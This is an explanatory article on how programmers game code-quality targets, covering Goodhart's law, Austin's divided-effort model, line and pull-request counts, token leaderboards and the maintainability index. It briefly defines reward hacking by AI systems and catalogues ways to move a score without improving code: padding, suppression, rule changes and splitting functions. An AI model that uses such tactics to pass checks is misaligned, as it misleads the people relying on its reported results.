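# How software teams game code-quality targets, and whether AI code generators do the same

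## What happens when a code measure becomes a target

A code measure is a number that a tool computes from a program's source code. Managers use such numbers to judge how good the code is and, often, how well its programmers are working. A code-quality target is a value of a measure that managers expect a team to reach, and they judge the team by whether it does. With most of these targets, a programmer can usually change the number without improving the code. Companies now also use some of the same measures to train and check AI systems that write code, which raises the question of whether those systems change the numbers in the same ways.

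### The measures and their appeal

The simplest measures count lines of code or files. Others measure structure. The best known of these is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code, which is roughly the number of decision points plus one. A function with two if-statements and one loop scores four. A function that scores forty takes more tests to cover and is probably harder to understand.

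Composite scores combine several counts into one number. The maintainability index, for example, is calculated from code volume, cyclomatic complexity, length and, in some versions, comments. According to lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, people like it because it is easy to compute and often agrees with intuition. Warning counts come from static analyzers, programs that inspect source code without running it and report suspected defects or style violations, sometimes wrongly. A warning may concern a value that could be missing when the program needs it, or a tab character where the house style requires spaces.

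Managers want these numbers because they can't read all the code, and many couldn't judge it if they did. Austin (1996) starts from the general form of this problem in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*. An employment contract doesn't spell out the work in advance, and the employee learns things about the job that the employer doesn't know, so the employer has trouble telling whether the work is any good. A figure on a dashboard seems to provide the missing information. Austin distinguishes measurement meant to motivate people from measurement meant only to inform, but argues that the distinction rarely holds up in practice. For example, a manager can use a figure for how late a project is running to set salaries. Employees know this, and unless trust is unusually high, they behave as though the figure will affect their pay.

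A measure may also fail to reflect what it is meant to estimate. In *Software-Related Measurement*, Kaner (2007) points out that people count bugs to estimate a product's reliability, its likely support costs, or a programmer's competence. Kaner and Bond (2004), in *Software Engineering Metrics*, illustrate the problem with a teacher who grades students by how close they sit to the lectern. The rule is precise and repeatable, but it does not measure how well the students have learned the subject. Kaner and Bond argue that software engineers seldom ask whether their own measures are better, and that even "lines of code" is hard to define because it depends on what counts as a line, what counts as code, and what theměasure is for.

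### Goodhart's law

The usual name for what happens when a measure becomes a target is Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how central banks in several countries tried to control inflation in the early 1970s by choosing a monetary figure that had kept a stable relationship with inflation and making that figure the target. In most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018).

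The best-known version of Goodhart's law is later and broader than the original. Marilyn Strathern wrote it in a 1997 article on audit in British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, quotes her sentence in connection with examination performance.

Neither sentence explains why this happens, and there seems to be more than one reason. Thomas and Uminsky summarise four that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, two of which matter a good deal for code. In the causal variant, the measure was correlated with the goal but did not cause it. For example, well-commented code may be easier to maintain because careful programmers tend to write comments, but ordering everybody to write more comments does not make anybody careful. This can happen without any bad faith. In the adversarial variant,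 people set out to exploit the measure.

The law is also a tendency, and its strength depends on how far the measure is from the goal. Bouwers, Visser and van Deursen have tracked several hundred systems for the Software Improvement Group, a Dutch consultancy. In *Getting what you measure*, they report that a measure moves towards the desired value as soon as somebody evaluates a team by it, which they regard as useful. If the speed of one operation is critical, they advise timing it every day and plotting the result where the team can see it. Speed can be measured directly, unlike maintainability, so the number is very nearly the goal. It is hard to see how a team could improve it without doing what the customer wants, except by tuning the program for the test alone, which takes some effort.

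Thomas and Uminsky apply Goodhart's law to machine learning. Training a model means adjusting it to improve a numerical score, so the measure is already the target. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system scores highly in training or evaluation without doing the intended task.

### Austin's model of divided effort

Austin gives the clearest account of how a target can do harm even when nobody cheats. He started from a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which an employee divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure some of them better than others. Austin added a customer and made the employee care about that customer.

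The model has an employer, an employee and a customer, and the customer alone decides what the work is worth. The employee divides effort between two kinds of task. For a programmer, these might be clearing analyzer warnings, which the employer can count, and thinking through the design, which the employer can't measure. The customer needs both in some proportion.

In the older two-party model, as Kaner describes it, an employee does no work if the employer measures nothing and pays a flat wage. In Austin's model, she does some work because she values satisfying the customer, and she divides her time in the way that serves the customer best. This assumes that she knows what the customer wants. Code Arcana's *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2018) identifies this assumption as critical, since many companies keep that knowledge in a separate product department.

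When the employer ties some pay to the warnings, the employee works more, but she also moves time from design to warnings. At first the extra work can outweigh the worse split of her time, so the customer gains. As the link between pay and warnings gets stronger, she moves more time out of design, and at some point the customer starts to lose.

The loss can become total when workers neglect what Austin calls a critical dimension. The book's glossary, part of which O'Reilly reproduces online, defines this as an aspect of a job without which the work has no value. In Austin's example, the staff of an employment agency interview job-seekers diligently but never contact an employer, so nobody gets a job.

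In an invented example, the value to the customer is the square root of the product of hours spent on a measured task and hours spent on an unmeasured one. For any given total, an even split then gives the most value, and spending no hours on either task gives zero.

| Link between pay and the measure | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Value to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
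| Weak | 16 | 9 | 12 |
| Strong | 27 | 3 | 9 |
| Pay depends on nothing else | 32 | 0 | 0 |

Value rises from 10 to 12 and then falls to zero, while the measured hours keep rising. Kaner's slides on Austin name two of the stages. The weak link already causes *distortion*, because 25 hours split evenly would have produced 12.5, but the customer is still better off than before. The strong link causes *dysfunction*, because value drops below what the employee would have delivered with no measurement. A manager who watches only the measured part sees steady progress throughout. Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister, software consultants who wrote the foreword to Austin's book, similarly describe dysfunction as a parameter that goes up comfortingly while the goal gets worse.

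Whether measuring part of a job does harm depends largely on what employees would do if nobody measured their work. If they would do nothing without supervision, partial measurement can't make matters worse, because there is no unmeasured work to lose. Kaner thinks that most writing on software measurement either assumes that employees would do nothing or accepts the customer's role and then dismisses the risk, and so advises that more measurement is always better. He finds the three-party version of the model closer to real workplaces. That seems right for programmers, many of whom plainly care whether their code works, though this is a judgement about people and doesn't follow from the model.

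An employer who could measure every critical dimension of the work could avoid distortion, but Kaner considers such full supervision impossible because it would mean managing every detail of everything. Adding a second or third measure may still help, to the extent that it covers something the customer needs and the earlier measures missed.

Austin says that his answers come mainly from the model itself, along with wide reading of earlier work and interviews with eight software measurement experts, some of whom disagreed with him. The book therefore describes a mechanism and a set of cases that fit it, but it doesn't estimate how often real teams end up on the falling part of the curve, or how closely pay must be tied to the measure before they do.

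*Measurement* (2002), an essay on the programmer Joel Spolsky's blog, Joel on Software, argues that if programmers are rewarded for writing a lot of code and fixing a lot of bugs, their best strategy is to write buggy code quickly and then fix it. If they are penalised for bugs instead, they have a reason to hide them, or to keep quiet about new code so that the testers find fewer. Spolsky is reasoning from incentives, not reporting on an actual team.

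### Telling gaming from its look-alikes

Gaming a code-quality target means knowingly moving a measure towards the target without improving the property it stands for. Austin's programmer who neglects design is not necessarily gaming anything. She may have repaired every warning properly, in which case the warning count is accurate and the damage is to the design.

A dashboard can show the same drop, from forty warnings on Monday to thirty on Friday, for four different reasons. The team may have repaired ten defects and improved the code. The programmers may have rearranged some code until ten warnings went away, sincerely believing that this fixed the defects. They may have investigated ten warnings, found that the analyzer was wrong about each, and marked them as false. Or they may have known that the ten defects were real and silenced the warnings anyway.

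A change that improves a code measure is a real improvement if it also improves the property being measured. If it doesn't, but the person who made it thought it would, the change is cosmetic and the result of a misunderstanding. If the person knew it wouldn't, the change is normally gaming.

An honest developer who dismisses a false warning isn't gaming the target, because there was no defect to repair. Her dismissal brings the count closer to the number of real problems, whereas gaming moves it further away. Taken literally, though, the two questions would classify her as gaming, since the code is the same as before and she knew it would be. So before applying either question to a dismissed warning, one has to ask whether the warning was right, and people can disagree about that in good faith.

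It is usually harder to establish whether the developer knew that an edit missed the point of the measure, because the same edit can come from a misunderstanding or from deliberate gaming. Bouwers and his colleagues give the example of a method (a named block of code that other code can call) with too many parameters, the separate inputs that a caller must supply. A long list can mean that the method does several jobs and should be split, or that some inputs belong together, such as a start date and an end date. Some developers instead pack all the inputs into one general-purpose container, which lowers the parameter count but makes the method no easier to read. Bouwers and his colleagues have met developers who made changes like this because they misunderstood the goal, and others who did so to game the measure. The code alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases. That requires an admission,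 an interview, a revealing note attached to the change, or at least a pattern that is hard to explain innocently.

### Four ways to move the number

The ways of improving a score without improving the code fall mostly into four patterns.

*Padding* means adding code, comments or tests because their quantity raises the score. For example, if the score rises with the share of comment lines, a programmer can add comments that only restate the code, such as "add one to the counter" above a line that does that.

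*Displacement* means moving a counted problem to a place where the tool does not count it. The container full of parameters is one example. Kaner predicts another, in which testers under pressure over bug counts tell programmers about bugs informally and keep them out of the tracking system.

*Suppression* means using a comment, annotation or filter to stop an analyzer from reporting a warning. For example, an analyzer warns that a value may be missing when the program reads it. The programmer adds an annotation above the line and the warning disappears, but the program still crashes when the value is missing.

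In a *rule change*, the team changes the settings instead of the code. A team with a dozen functions above its complexity limit of 10 can raise the limit to 20, and most or all of them will then pass.

These labels don't show whether a team was gaming the target. Padding is hard to defend once the motive is clear, but suppressing a warning is the ordinary way to record that it is false, and changing the rules is often good practice too. Bouwers and colleagues describe teams that switched on a static analyzer with its default settings and got hundreds of thousands of violations, partly from checks as trivial as tabs versus spaces. Some of those teams gave up and ignored the tool. Others kept only the checks that mattered for their current goals, fixed the remaining violations, and could then add stricter checks gradually. At first, their violation count would have fallen as steeply as that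 of a team hiding its problems. The difference would only have become visible later, in whether the team brought checks back.

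## Lines of code and other counts of output

Padding, displacement, suppression and rule changes all depend on programmers responding to the number they are judged by. Gerald Weinberg and Edward Schulman tested whether they do in "Goals and Performance in Computer Programming", published in *Human Factors* in 1974. The experiment shows that programmers take a stated goal seriously, at the expense of other things, but it doesn't prove that they game their targets.

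### Five teams and five goals

Weinberg also described the experiment in a later book on software requirements. In a typical run, five teams received the same program specification except for one sentence, which told each team what to put first: the fewest hours of programming, the fewest statements, the least memory, the clearest program or the clearest output. Four teams came first on their own goal. The book ranks the fifth, which had to write the clearest program, "1-2" on that goal.

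Barry Boehm's textbook *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) reprints the teams' ranks on all five goals. In them, the team asked to write the clearest program is second best on that goal.

| The team's goal | Hours | Statements | Memory | Program clarity | Output clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest hours | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Fewest statements | 2–3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Least memory | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
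| Clearest program | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Clearest output | 2–3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The team that hurried wrote the least readable program. The team that tried to save memory took the longest, and the team with the clearest output used the most statements and the most memory. No team did well on every goal, although some goals were compatible, since a program with few statements also tends to need little memory.

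One limit of the design is that only one team worked on each goal, so a difference between two goals may be a difference between two groups of people. That can't be the whole explanation, because a team that was simply better should have led in most columns, and only the clearest-output team leads in more than one. Luck is also unlikely, because if the ranks had been random, the chance of four given teams each winning on its own goal would have been about 1 in 600. The more serious limit is that ranks don't show how far apart the teams were, so a team could have come first by three statements or by three hundred.

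Nobody in the experiment gamed anything, either. Gaming requires a gap between a number and the property it stands for, and the team that minimised statements had been asked to do just that, not to write good code that would be judged by its statement count. Weinberg concluded that, in many cases, buyers who complained that programmers didn't deliver what they wanted had never clearly told them what that was. The experiment suggests that a manager who asks for lines of code will get them, but it varied an instruction, not a reward, so it can't show what happens when pay or a job depends on the result.

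### Why a higher count can mean less work done

Lines of code are a poor target, even for programmers who aren't trying to cheat, because the count depends on layout. A lecture slide from the University of Michigan shows a loop that prints a word a hundred times, written first on one line and then on seven. The usual remedies are to ignore blank lines and comments, to ignore lines of fewer than two characters, and to run the code through a formatter before counting. These deal with layout, but the count also depends on the programming language.

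Capers Jones, who has written about software productivity since the 1970s, is known for a paradox about that choice. Suppose a company can build the same feature in either of two languages. Language A needs 10,000 lines and language B needs 2,500, because each line of B does more. Writing the code takes ten months in A and four in B. Everything else, such as agreeing on the requirements, writing the manual and training the users, takes five months with either language.

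| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Months of coding | 10 | 4 |
| Months of other work | 5 | 5 |
| Total months | 15 | 9 |
| Lines per month | 667 | 278 |

Measured by lines per month, the team using A is more than twice as productive as the team using B, but it takes six months longer to deliver the same thing. Cost per line also misleads in A's favor. At $10,000 a month, the work costs $150,000 with A and $90,000 with B, but a line costs $15 with A and $36 with B.

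Part of the effect comes from the five months of other work, which B spreads over a quarter as many lines. But B looks worse even on coding alone, at 625 lines a month against 1,000, because its programmers write 75% fewer lines and save only 60% of the coding time. The count would be less misleading if both teams used the same language, though it would still penalize, to a lesser degree, a programmer who found a shorter solution.

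Line counts can still be useful for planning. In *Estimating Software Costs*, Jones describes a common method in which a planner divides the size of an application, about 10,000 statements in COBOL, an old business language, by an assumed rate of 500 statements a month to get 20 months of effort. He also gives the application's size as 100 function points, a unit that measures what a program does for its users instead of how much text it contains. If the feature in the table were also worth 100 function points, the team using A would deliver 6.7 a month and the team using B 11.1, which ranks the two correctly.

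In a set of slides, Denisov Blanch and Obstbaum (2024) argue that counting lines encourages verbose and redundant code. They argue that counting commits (individual saved changes to a project) or pull requests (bundles of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review and merge) encourages artificially small ones. They also expect a team judged by story points, its own estimates of how hard each task is, to inflate those estimates. Like Spolsky's claim about bug counts, these are predictions from incentives, and the slides contain no actual cases.

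LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed nearly 1,000 engineering leaders and found that 70% avoid measuring lines of code and 47% avoid measuring pull requests. Their reasons included how easy such counts are to game.

Output counts are also noisy, even when nobody games them. In *No Silver Bullets*, Flournoy, Lee and Wu (2025) analysed cycle time, the time between the opening and closing of a work ticket, for 11,398 people in 216 organisations. People who merged more pull requests had somewhat shorter cycle times, but so much variation remained, both between people and from month to month for the same person, that any single figure was a weak guide to how somebody usually performs. A ranking of engineers based on one month's numbers therefore depends a good deal on chance. Kent Beck, the programmer who devised the extreme programming method, warns in *Measuring Programmer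 Influence, Kinda Sorta* that contribution data stops being reliable once a manager has used it to fire or promote somebody.

### The stories from IBM, Apple and Twitter

Three well-known stories about counting lines come up again and again, and the evidence behind them is uneven.

IBM and Microsoft developed the operating system OS/2 together in the 1980s. In the 1996 television documentary *Triumph of the Nerds*, Microsoft executive Steve Ballmer said that IBM sized every project in K-LOCs, or thousands of lines of code, and wanted to base payment on them. He said Microsoft objected that if one of its developers found a way to do in 4,000 lines what would otherwise take 20,000, the company would earn less for a smaller and faster program.

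Ballmer had first-hand knowledge, but he had been on one side of a partnership that ended badly, and he was speaking years afterwards. His complaint was about payment between two companies, not bonuses for individual programmers. His account is decent evidence that Microsoft saw the incentive and disliked it, but it doesn't show that anyone acted on it, since he didn't describe anybody padding code to earn more.

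The Apple story has a better source, though still a sympathetic one. Andy Hertzfeld, a member of the original Macintosh team, tells it on his website, Folklore. In early 1982 the managers of Apple's Lisa computer began tracking each engineer's progress with a form, due every Friday, that had a space for the number of lines of code written that week. Bill Atkinson, who wrote the Lisa's graphics library, had just replaced a central part of it with a simpler, more general method that ran almost six times faster. The new version was about 2,000 lines shorter, so he entered -2000 on the form. A few weeks later the managers stopped asking him to fill it in.

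Hertzfeld worked with Atkinson and gives dates and technical details that others could have contradicted, but he was writing about twenty years later and admits that he doesn't know how the managers reacted. Atkinson reported an accurate figure that made his best work of the week look like negative work, which is Jones's paradox within a single program. This was the reverse of gaming, although people tell it as a story about gaming.

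The Twitter story is the most recent, but it has the weakest evidence on the point that matters. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, employees told reporters that managers had asked engineers to print out the code they had written in the previous 30 to 60 days for review, and had then told them to shred the pages. In November Musk emailed the remaining engineers to ask for a summary of what their code had achieved over about six months, with up to ten screenshots of its most salient lines. News organisations published the email, so that request is well documented.

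The email asks for important lines, though, not for a large number of them. The claim that the company counted lines to decide whom to dismiss comes from unnamed employees. LeadDev treats it as common knowledge, contrasting the 70% of leaders who avoid line counts with "Elon Musk's school of engineering management". A review of recent printouts would certainly favour people who had recently written a lot. But there is no documented case of a Twitter engineer inflating a line count in response, and the reviews came so suddenly that few would have had time to do so.

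### A company that asked for twice as many pull requests

These cases offer little evidence because few companies let outsiders see what happened to their numbers after they set a target. A recent exception is an unnamed mid-sized business software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineering organisation a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

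The researchers obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs showing who used AI coding tools and how much. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company had reached its target in the tenth month.

He and colleagues then estimated how much of the rise came from the AI tools. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using the tools, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. If everybody in the company had responded to the target by splitting their work into 10% more pull requests, the subtraction would remove that 10%. Using their preferred version of this method, they estimated that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026.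 Most of that increase built up over months of use, and only about 12% came when developers started.

That leaves a large part of the doubling in the company-wide trend, where the effects of better AI models, new procedures and a shared response to the target can't be separated. So the researchers ran four checks for gaming.

The timing does not fit a simple reaction to pressure, which should have appeared soon after the email and among everybody. The change at the mandate date was only about 10%, and the larger gains came when individual developers started using the tools.

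The median size of the pull requests rose from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. Splitting work into smaller pull requests is the obvious way to game a count of them, and the slides from 2024 predicted it. Yegor Denisov-Blanch, who presented those slides, also co-wrote this study, so he was in effect checking his own prediction, and he didn't find the splitting he had predicted.

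Routine work did not make up most of the increase. At the April 2026 level of use, pull requests with new features had grown by a factor of 2.1 per developer and bug fixes by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. Longer hours also explained little of the gain. Developers were active about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside office hours rose from 7% to 11%, but the extra days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

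Together, the checks make it very unlikely that splitting is the main explanation, but they are less convincing against padding. The size check uses one count of output to support another, and an AI tool can lengthen a change with almost no effort from the developer who submits it. The growth in bug fixes is ambiguous too, since Spolsky's programmer who writes buggy code quickly and then repairs it would also produce many of them. The company's data couldn't show whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones. However, the researchers found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. They also say that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

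The target did not cover code review. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company handed review over to software to cope with the increase.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
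| A review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |

Austin's model predicts something like this, because the company measured merging but not reviewing. In his model, employees take time away from the unmeasured task, but the mechanism here seems to have been different. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, and approved twice as many without comment. Reviewers did as much careful reading as before, but there was far more code to review, and the company's measure of success rose regardless.

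It is hard to tell whether the code got worse. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since this measure wouldn't reveal outages, undiscovered defects or code that will be difficult to change in two years.

The study covers one company, where unlimited AI budgets and many new projects favoured the tools. In the company's code from before 2022, the gain from AI was small and could have been chance. Developers also chose when to start using the tools, and other statistical methods give gains from adoption as low as 14%. The rise in cost is more certain. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. AI fees per pull request therefore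 rose more than tenfold.

### Code written and software released

Pull requests are still an early step toward software that customers use, which is what a company wants. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) study the gap between the two. They combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with data on which AI tools those developers used. They then matched developers who adopted a tool with similar ones who hadn't, and compared what happened to each group.

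Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line as the programmer types. The cumulative rise reached 140% once developers added interactive coding agents, which carry out instructions step by step, and 180% with autonomous agents, which work alone. The effect was smaller on measures closer to finished software, with the number of projects rising by 50% and releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

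They attribute this to the human steps in between. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and release it to customers, and AI can't easily replace that effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for AI and human effort, which is close to zero.

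A simple calculation gives a feel for the number. Suppose that machine effort and human effort matter equally to a release, that machine effort becomes 2.8 times as large (a rise of 180%), and that human effort stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is

output = (½ × 2.8⁻³ + ½ × 1⁻³)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

so output rises by about 24%. Even unlimited machine effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption made for the example, but the result is not far from the 30% that the researchers observed.

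As far as the data show, nobody set these developers a target, so this isn't evidence of gaming, but it still matters to anyone setting one. When programmers typed every line, a 180% rise in commits would have required an enormous amount of work, and some of it would probably have reached customers. With an autonomous agent, commits can rise that much while releases rise far less and use doesn't rise at all. Commits and pull requests are therefore less reliable targets than they were before these tools, even if every engineer is honest.

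### Rankings by AI use

Some employers have judged engineers by how much AI they use, which is an input to their work rather than an output. He and colleagues cite two early examples. Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company, called effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee in 2025, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who wouldn't adopt the tools.

By March 2026 the practice was known as tokenmaxxing. A token is roughly a fragment of a word, and AI companies measure and charge for text in tokens. Managers at Meta and Shopify had begun to consider AI use in performance reviews, according to The Indian Express' *Tech workers go all-in on AI, but returns may be flattening*, which reprints a New York Times report. Two people familiar with the companies told the reporter that Meta and OpenAI also had internal leaderboards of each employee's token use.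 One OpenAI engineer had processed 210 billion tokens in a week.

Such a figure is easier to reach than it looks. Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, told the same reporter that a single agent running continuously uses about 700 million tokens a week. At that rate, 300 agents would match the OpenAI engineer's total, whether or not they did anything useful. A token count measures what goes into the work, so it is an even worse measure of the code's value than a line count. A programmer who needs three attempts to explain a task to an AI tool will score higher than one who needs only one.

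The one reported case of inflated counts comes from Meta, where some employees reportedly left AI agents running idle for long periods to climb a leaderboard that ranked them by token use (一色, *AIを使わないエンジニアは「仕事をしていない」*). An employee had built the leaderboard, which handed out badges and titles such as "Cache Wizard", according to The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*, which draws on reporting by the technology news site The Information. Isshiki, a Japanese trade journalist, adds that the leaderboard was named Claudenomics after the AI model Claude, covered more than 85,000 employees and gave titles to the top 250.

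If that is accurate, it is gaming in the full sense, because the employees knew that the agents were achieving nothing and ran them anyway to climb a ranking that rewarded quantity, much like padding. However, the evidence is second-hand and includes no names, numbers or admission. What the employees stood to gain is also unclear. The leaderboard was a colleague's informal project with joke titles, but Meta's managers were considering AI use in reviews at around the same time, so an employee might reasonably have assumed that someone important was looking, as Austin would have expected. The leaderboard has since been taken down.

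The share of code that AI writes is another tempting target, and it depends heavily on labelling. At the company with the doubling mandate, about 90% of pull requests carried a "created by AI" label by April 2026. He and colleagues used tool logs rather than the label to determine who had adopted AI, because the label could miss or misattribute the tools' help. They don't report anyone inflating the share. An employer that rewarded a high share would have to decide how much AI help makes a change AI-written, and the engineers applying the label would benefit from a broad definition.

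Opinion of usage rankings soured quickly once companies saw the bills. Scott Wu, the head of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, thinks that technology companies got "carried away" with leaderboards and should judge employees on output, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards*. Output is a better measure than usage, although pull requests are output too. One executive privately estimated that his company's token spending had risen from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July, and the company had no plans to cut back, reports Lichtenberg (2026), in *'You just hired a million bad employees'*. Others have cut back, with large companies now capping how much AI their employees may use and sending only the hardest requests to the most expensive models, according to The Information's *Cognition's Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing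 to the Most Efficient Engineers*.

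## The maintainability index

The maintainability index is meant to show how easy a program will be to change later, with a higher score meaning easier maintenance. This is closer to what managers want to know than lines of code, pull requests or tokens, which show how much programmers produce or consume. But most of the score depends on size, so a programmer can raise it a lot by splitting functions in half or adding comments.

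### Where the formula came from

Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister developed the index at the University of Idaho in the early 1990s. *Metrics for Assessing a Software System's Maintainability* (Oman and Hagemeister, 1992) arranged the known influences on maintainability in a tree, defined a measure for each one, and discussed how to combine the measures into a single number. Their first formula, which differed from the one tools use today, was a product of weighted scores, each showing how far the code was from a value known to be good, according to the 1992 description quoted in Bugayenko's lecture slides, *Maintainability Index*.

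*Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"* (van Deursen, 2014) describes the statistical method behind the later formula. The researchers took Hewlett-Packard systems of 1,000 to 10,000 lines, written in C and Pascal in the late 1980s, and engineers rated the maintainability of each from 1 to 100. The researchers then computed 40 measures for each system and used regression to find the weights that best predicted the engineers' ratings. Coleman, Ash and colleagues built about 50 such models, according to a passage that Bugayenko quotes, and picked one with four measures (*Using metrics to evaluate software system maintainability*, 1994).

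Accounts differ on how many systems there were. Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser (2007), in *A Practical Model for Measuring Maintainability*, write of "a large number", while van Deursen says there were only a few, and neither gives a figure. A later test, from 1994, hints at the scale of this work. Oppedijk (2008), in *Comparison of the SIG Maintainability Model and the Maintainability Index*, reports that an early version of the index had a correlation of 0.83 with human ratings in that test, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between the two rankings was also 0.83, but only the first result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That combination fits a sample of about six systems, since with seven both would have been significant.

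A correlation of 0.83 is high, and Oppedijk lists further tests on C, Pascal, FORTRAN and Ada programs in which the index closely matched the judgments of the engineers who maintained them. But with 40 measures, 50 candidate models and perhaps only a handful of systems, at least one formula was likely to fit the original ratings well by chance.

The index spread anyway, partly because Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute recommended it in 1997 as potentially very useful for American military systems. The institute also advised users to test the weights on each major system before relying on them. Van Deursen complains that the companies selling analysis tools copied the 1994 weights without testing them.

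### The terms of the formula

The institute's version of the formula is

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln(LOC) + 50 sin(√(2.4 CM))

where V is Halstead volume, G is cyclomatic complexity, LOC is the number of lines of code and CM measures comments. For a whole system, each of these is an average over its modules. A module here is the smallest unit that does a job, usually a function or method.

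Halstead volume is a measure of size that Maurice Halstead introduced in 1977. It divides the code into operators, such as plus signs and calls to other functions, and operands, such as variables and constants. If N is the total number of operators and operands, and n is the number of different ones, then

V = N × log₂(n)

A University of Michigan lecture counts the operators and operands in a small C program that averages three numbers. The program uses 12 different operators a total of 27 times and 7 different operands a total of 15 times. N is therefore 42 and n is 19, so V is 42 × 4.25, or about 178. Halstead never defined exactly what counts as an operator because he thought it was obvious, so two tools can compute different volumes, and therefore different index scores, for the same program.

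G is an extended form of cyclomatic complexity. Most tools calculate it by counting each condition in a compound test separately, so "if A is 0 and B is 1" adds two to the count instead of one. LOC is the number of physical lines, so layout affects the score.

The logarithms, written ln, make the score depend on proportional changes in size. Doubling the number of lines lowers the score by 11 points, whether a function grows from 10 lines to 20 or from 500 to 1,000. Doubling the volume lowers it by almost 4 points. Complexity has much less effect, with ten extra decision points lowering the score by only 2.3.

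The comment term replaced a simpler one that added 0.99 points for every comment line in the average module, with no limit (Welker, 2001, *The Software Maintainability Index Revisited*). A programmer could have gained about 50 points by adding an average of 50 comment lines per module. Later studies found the index too sensitive to comments, so the researchers capped the points from comments at 50.

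The institute gives 2.4, but Coleman and colleagues (1994) and Heitlager and colleagues give 2.46. Oppedijk finds that the difference hardly matters. The larger number was probably chosen because it makes the sine term peak almost exactly when the code is all comments.

### A worked example

Take a function with a volume of 1,000, a complexity of 10, 50 lines and no comments. Its score is

171 − 35.9 − 2.3 − 63.4 = 69.4

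Suppose a programmer arbitrarily splits the function at line 25 and makes the first half call the second. Each half has 25 lines and a volume of about 500. The original had nine decision points, so each half has 4.5 on average and a complexity of 5.5. The average score rises to about 85, although the program does the same thing and a reader now has to jump between two functions to follow it. Splitting the original function into quarters raises the average to about 101.

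Welker calls this kind of over-division "fracturing". The pieces become less coherent and depend more on each other, so people find the system harder to maintain even though the index goes up. A programmer can gain 11 points with even less effort by putting two statements on each line, which halves LOC and changes nothing else, though an automatic formatter would undo it.

Comments have a comparable effect if CM is a fraction, so that 10% is 0.1. At 10% they add about 24 points, and at 20% about 32. But some authors read CM as a percentage and enter 10 instead of 0.1. The sine then alternates between positive and negative as comments increase, and code with 10% comments loses about 49 points.

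| Version of the function | Score |
|---|---|
| No comments | 69 |
| No comments, cut in half | 85 |
| 10% comments, as a fraction | 93 |
| 20% comments, as a fraction | 101 |
| 10% comments, as a percentage | 20 |
| 20% comments, as a percentage | 99 |

Oppedijk shows that the index's inventors meant the share of comments to be entered as a fraction, not a percentage. Their 1995 paper calls 0.49 a very high value. The mistake is easy to miss because the two readings differ by only two points at 20% comments. A programmer whose tool uses the percentage reading could add comments in good faith and see the score drop sharply.

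### Microsoft's version and the thresholds

Microsoft added the index to Visual Studio, its programming environment, in 2007. It removed the comment term and rescaled the rest:

MI = max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln(LOC)) × 100/171)

The old scale had no lower limit. Microsoft explained in *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) that code near zero was already clearly hard to maintain, so negative scores were not useful. On the new scale the 50-line function scores 41, and cutting the function in half raises the score to 50.

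| Rating | Original, with comments | Original, without comments | Visual Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85 or more | 50 or more | 20 to 100 (green) |
| Moderate | 65 to 85 | no such band | 10 to 19 (yellow) |
| Low | below 65 | below 50 | 0 to 9 (red) |

The function's score of 69 is therefore "moderate" on the scale with comments and "high" on the scale without them. Three comment lines would raise the score past 85 on the first scale, even if the tool also counted them as lines of code.

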